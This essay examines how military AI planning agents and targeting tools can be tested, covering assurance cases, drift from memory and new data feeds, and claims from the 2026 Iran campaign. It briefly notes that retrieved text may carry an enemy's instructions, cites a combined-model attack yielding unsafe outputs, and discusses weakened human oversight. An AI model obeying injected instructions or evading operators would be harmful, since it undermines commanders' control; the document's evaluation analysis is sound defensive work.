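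Outsiders will find it harder to follow such results in future. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has decided to stop publishing them and argues that cuts to the test office will save money. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked the defence secretary to justify the cuts and the classification of the reports. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the GAO found staff reductions had let weapons reach users with "undocumented shortfalls".

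### Comparing the experiments with a war

*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that AI-supported systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, adds that the approach works and that the question now is how to extend it to more than three million users.

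These claims resemble the experimental results, but they measure different things.

| | Experiments | Operation Epic Fury |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Software made recommendations in under 10 seconds (DASH 2) | Targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds", with no start or end point given |
| Quantity | Two tools each produced more than 6,000 options (DASH 2) | Forces struck about 13,000 targets |
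| Quality | Graders judged 97 per cent of the best tool's plans viable (DASH 3) | Stanley gives no error rate |
| Baseline | People working without the tools | Earlier practice, with no details |

Stanley also says the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell from weeks to hours. If so, the "seconds" probably refer to one step in a process that still takes hours. Kane and Chaudhry note that the operational tempo was more than twice that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but aircraft, weapons and sensors also changed in those 23 years.

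The campaign shows that staffs used these tools heavily in a real war, which no experiment could show, but it can't establish how many of the targets they would have found without the tools, or how many of the tools' suggestions were wrong.

*Media Monitor* (2026) reports a result closer to what a commander would want to know. It summarises a Breaking Defense item about an e-book from the AI vendor Scale AI, and concerns Thunderforge, a Pentagon programme that uses AI agents for planning. Planning teams reportedly completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality. This is weak evidence, because the summary attributes the test only to an unnamed "leading defense research organization".

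Still, the comparison is between teams with and without the tool, and the gain is much smaller than in DASH 3, where planning time fell from 19 minutes to under one minute. The smaller gain would make sense if the software drafts in seconds and people then spend most of their time reading, arguing and deciding.

### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

An assurance case is a structured justification for trusting a system in a particular use. Richard and colleagues divide it into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims are statements that must be true for the system to be acceptable. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument is the reasoning from those observations, made under test conditions, to a claim about the system in use.

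The claim might be that a planning tool helps battle managers write more viable plans on their own network. The evidence might be that, in an unclassified trial, 80 per cent of crews' plans were viable with the tool and 60 per cent without it. The argument would have to explain why the trial's invented weapons data, borrowed equipment and two-week-old version of the software don't matter. Report writers can easily leave out this argument because a report with a clear claim and a large number already looks complete.

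Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak point for AI agents. An agent combines a model with memory, tools and a control loop to pursue a goal over many steps. The Pentagon launched an agent programme in June 2026. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options within seconds. Commanders will make every decision, and the programme will undergo "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, notes persistent concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

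### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

To find out what such testing could establish, Richard and colleagues extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices.

| What testers assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|
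| They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It makes up actions as it goes. Two reassignments of a unit can look alike, though one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses which sources to search, and retrieved text may contain an enemy's instructions |
| The set of connected systems stays fixed | Data feeds, tools and subagents can join after approval |
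| Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can carry over between runs |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities, and a sensible change can look the same as a misunderstanding |
| Parts behave together much as they did alone | Agents send one another text written on the spot, so a fault may appear only in the combined plan |
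| An operator can supervise the system | It works fast and delegates, which leaves less time to step in and makes it harder to know what it is doing |

Delegation causes the least obvious problems. In one of their scenarios, a planning agent assigns supply, strikes and reconnaissance to three subagents. Each returns a valid plan, but the plans assume different positions and timetables for the same forces. Human planners might have noticed the mismatch while talking to one another, but the agent has replaced those conversations.

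Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows that approving each part separately does not ensure that the whole system is safe.

Command software gains new uses and data sources after it enters service. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that the Pentagon keeps finding new uses for Maven, including logistics, force readiness and budgeting data. Stanley says that teams added new sources of signals intelligence during the Iran campaign and met requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. A unit at war will want such additions immediately, even if they make earlier test results less reliable.

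Richard and colleagues inferred most of these problems from descriptions of agents and test methods, not from trials of military agents, and classified programmes may already have solutions. Human staffs also remember, delegate and reinterpret their orders, and nobody retests an officer after each new experience. But armed forces have long experience of training, inspecting and replacing officers, and very little with agents.

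### A planning agent that changed after its test

Suppose testers give an agent 100 different planning problems, and graders find 85 per cent of its plans viable. In the test, the agent uses three data feeds and starts each problem with an empty memory. A unit then adds a satellite feed and lets the agent keep notes for three months. The model and its version number stay the same.

| Test result | Does it survive? |
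|---|---|
| The agent calculates fuel and range correctly | Yes, if ordinary software does the sums and the figures still come from the same feeds |
| A separate program blocks strikes in a no-fire zone | Yes, if every strike still goes through it, but someone must check the positions from the new feed |
| The agent flags corrupted radar messages | Perhaps for radar, after a quick check with the old test messages. Satellite data needs new ones |
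| The staff alone writes viable plans 60 per cent of the time | Only if the staff would not also have the satellite feed without the agent |
| The agent's own plans are viable 85 per cent of the time | Retest |
| Its plans vary little from run to run | Retest, because the starting memory has changed |
| Operators catch half of its unsound plans | Retest, because new kinds of mistake may be harder to notice |

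The retest should cover the two changes separately and together. These results are invented:

| | Empty memory | Three months of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Original feeds | 85% viable | 84% viable |
| Satellite feed added | 88% viable | 70% viable |

On its own, the satellite feed helps a little and memory barely matters. Someone who tested each change separately would expect about 87 per cent with both, but the real figure is 70 per cent.

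The fast vessel could explain the difference. During the three months, the agent guessed that fast boats from a certain harbour were smugglers and stored the guess alongside actual sightings. The guess did no harm with the original feeds because they seldom showed where a boat had come from. The satellite feed shows that the vessel left that harbour, so the agent applies its guess and puts an attacker at the bottom of the list.

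With 100 plans in each group, the unexpected drop of 17 points is a little over twice its standard error, which is enough to justify stopping to investigate. The agent can work through more problems without a crew, so a larger sample requires little beyond the graders' time.

### Narrower claims with an expiry date

Richard and colleagues conclude that public testing methods can't support a broad claim such as "this agent plans operations reliably". They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature. For the agent in the example, one might read:

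*Until 30 June, using these four data feeds, the agent may draft plans for intercepting surface vessels in this area. A battle manager must approve each plan, and a separate program will block any strike in a no-fire zone.*

When the mission is limited, testers know which situations to sample. Richard and colleagues borrow the idea from driverless cars, whose makers specify the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. They acknowledge that a battlefield is harder to specify. An enemy, unlike bad weather, may well search for the agent's limits.

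The separate program checks each action just before the agent carries it out. This works for a no-fire zone, which has coordinates, but much less well for a commander's intention, which nobody can write down as exactly. Testers should also examine the steps that led to a plan, since an agent can reach an acceptable plan after using the wrong tool or an outdated report.

Testers first run the same problem many times with the model, tools and starting memory held fixed, so that they can tell a real change from ordinary variation. Suppose the agent chooses the coastal battery in 6 of 20 runs and the fighter in the rest. If it chooses the battery in 8 of 20 runs a month later, the difference is well within chance, but 16 of 20 would indicate a real change.

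In service, the unit can keep a frozen copy of the agent as the testers approved it and periodically give it a sample of live inputs. If both versions receive the same inputs but only the frozen copy treats the fast vessel as urgent, the working agent's memory is a likely cause. Labelling each stored item with its source would help the unit find the bad guess. The unit also has to remove any copies of the guess that the agent has passed to subagents.

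Evidence should expire after a set time, or sooner if someone adds a feed, changes the model or sees behaviour outside the measured range. A named person should then decide whether to retest, restrict or withdraw the agent. Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger this review, and Richard and colleagues list the question among the main unresolved problems. If the threshold is too low, the unit will be retesting constantly, and if it is too high, changes will rarely cause evidence to expire early.

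The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gave a similar diagnosis 16 months before the Pentagon announced Agent Network. It warns that unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input and frequent updates make it hard to generalise from particular tests. It recommends that testers join a project from the start, help make its requirements testable and influence how units will use the product. It also supports continuously validating systems in the field and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs. However, it leaves the emerging issues of testing generative AI to later editions, so it offers limited help with agents built on language models.

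### Fielding early and learning in use

Supporters of early fielding argue that developers can learn what staffs need only by working beside them. Stanley says Maven's engineers found that even excellent image recognition was little use to analysts who had to switch between eight disconnected screens. The engineers then joined military units to study how people worked. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports similar work at US Transportation Command during the Iran war. Delaying fielding also leaves staffs without a useful tool, and the tested model may be obsolete by the time it is approved.

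Operational use can also reveal failures that a test would probably miss because they are rare. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a disastrous error. A test of 200 plans has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. In a campaign with 13,000 planned strikes, the error would occur about 13 times. But some of those strikes might hit a hospital or a friendly unit, so operational use is a terrible way to discover the error.

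Kane and Chaudhry agree that the Pentagon needed to remove many obstacles to adopting AI, but they object that it did not build up its ability to evaluate what it adopts. A January 2026 strategy required adoption of leading models within 30 days of release and let a board waive testing requirements that are not set by law. A presidential memorandum in June called for reliable and controllable AI but assigned no office or funding to ensure it. The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

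They add that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has identified where it fails. That is plausible, but in targeting, the opposite danger of trusting the model too much may be worse.

The case for learning in use is strongest when mistakes do little harm and staff can see them. Staff usually discover a bad supply plan when a truck arrives half empty. But a vessel that a targeting tool wrongly ignored may never appear in any record, and staff can't tell from a burned-out building whether it was the right target. Units that field a tool early therefore need to record what it proposed, what the staff changed and what happened, and to investigate a sample of what it rejected. DOT&E also plans to collect data from the early use of new systems for its evaluations.

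For targeting, a unit could first run the tool on live data while the staff plans without seeing its answers. This would test the tool on real messages, new feeds and a real enemy before anyone acted on its advice. It might delay the tool's use by a few weeks. The unit could then compare the two sets of plans, using the staff's as the kind of baseline that Stanley's account of the Iran campaign lacks.
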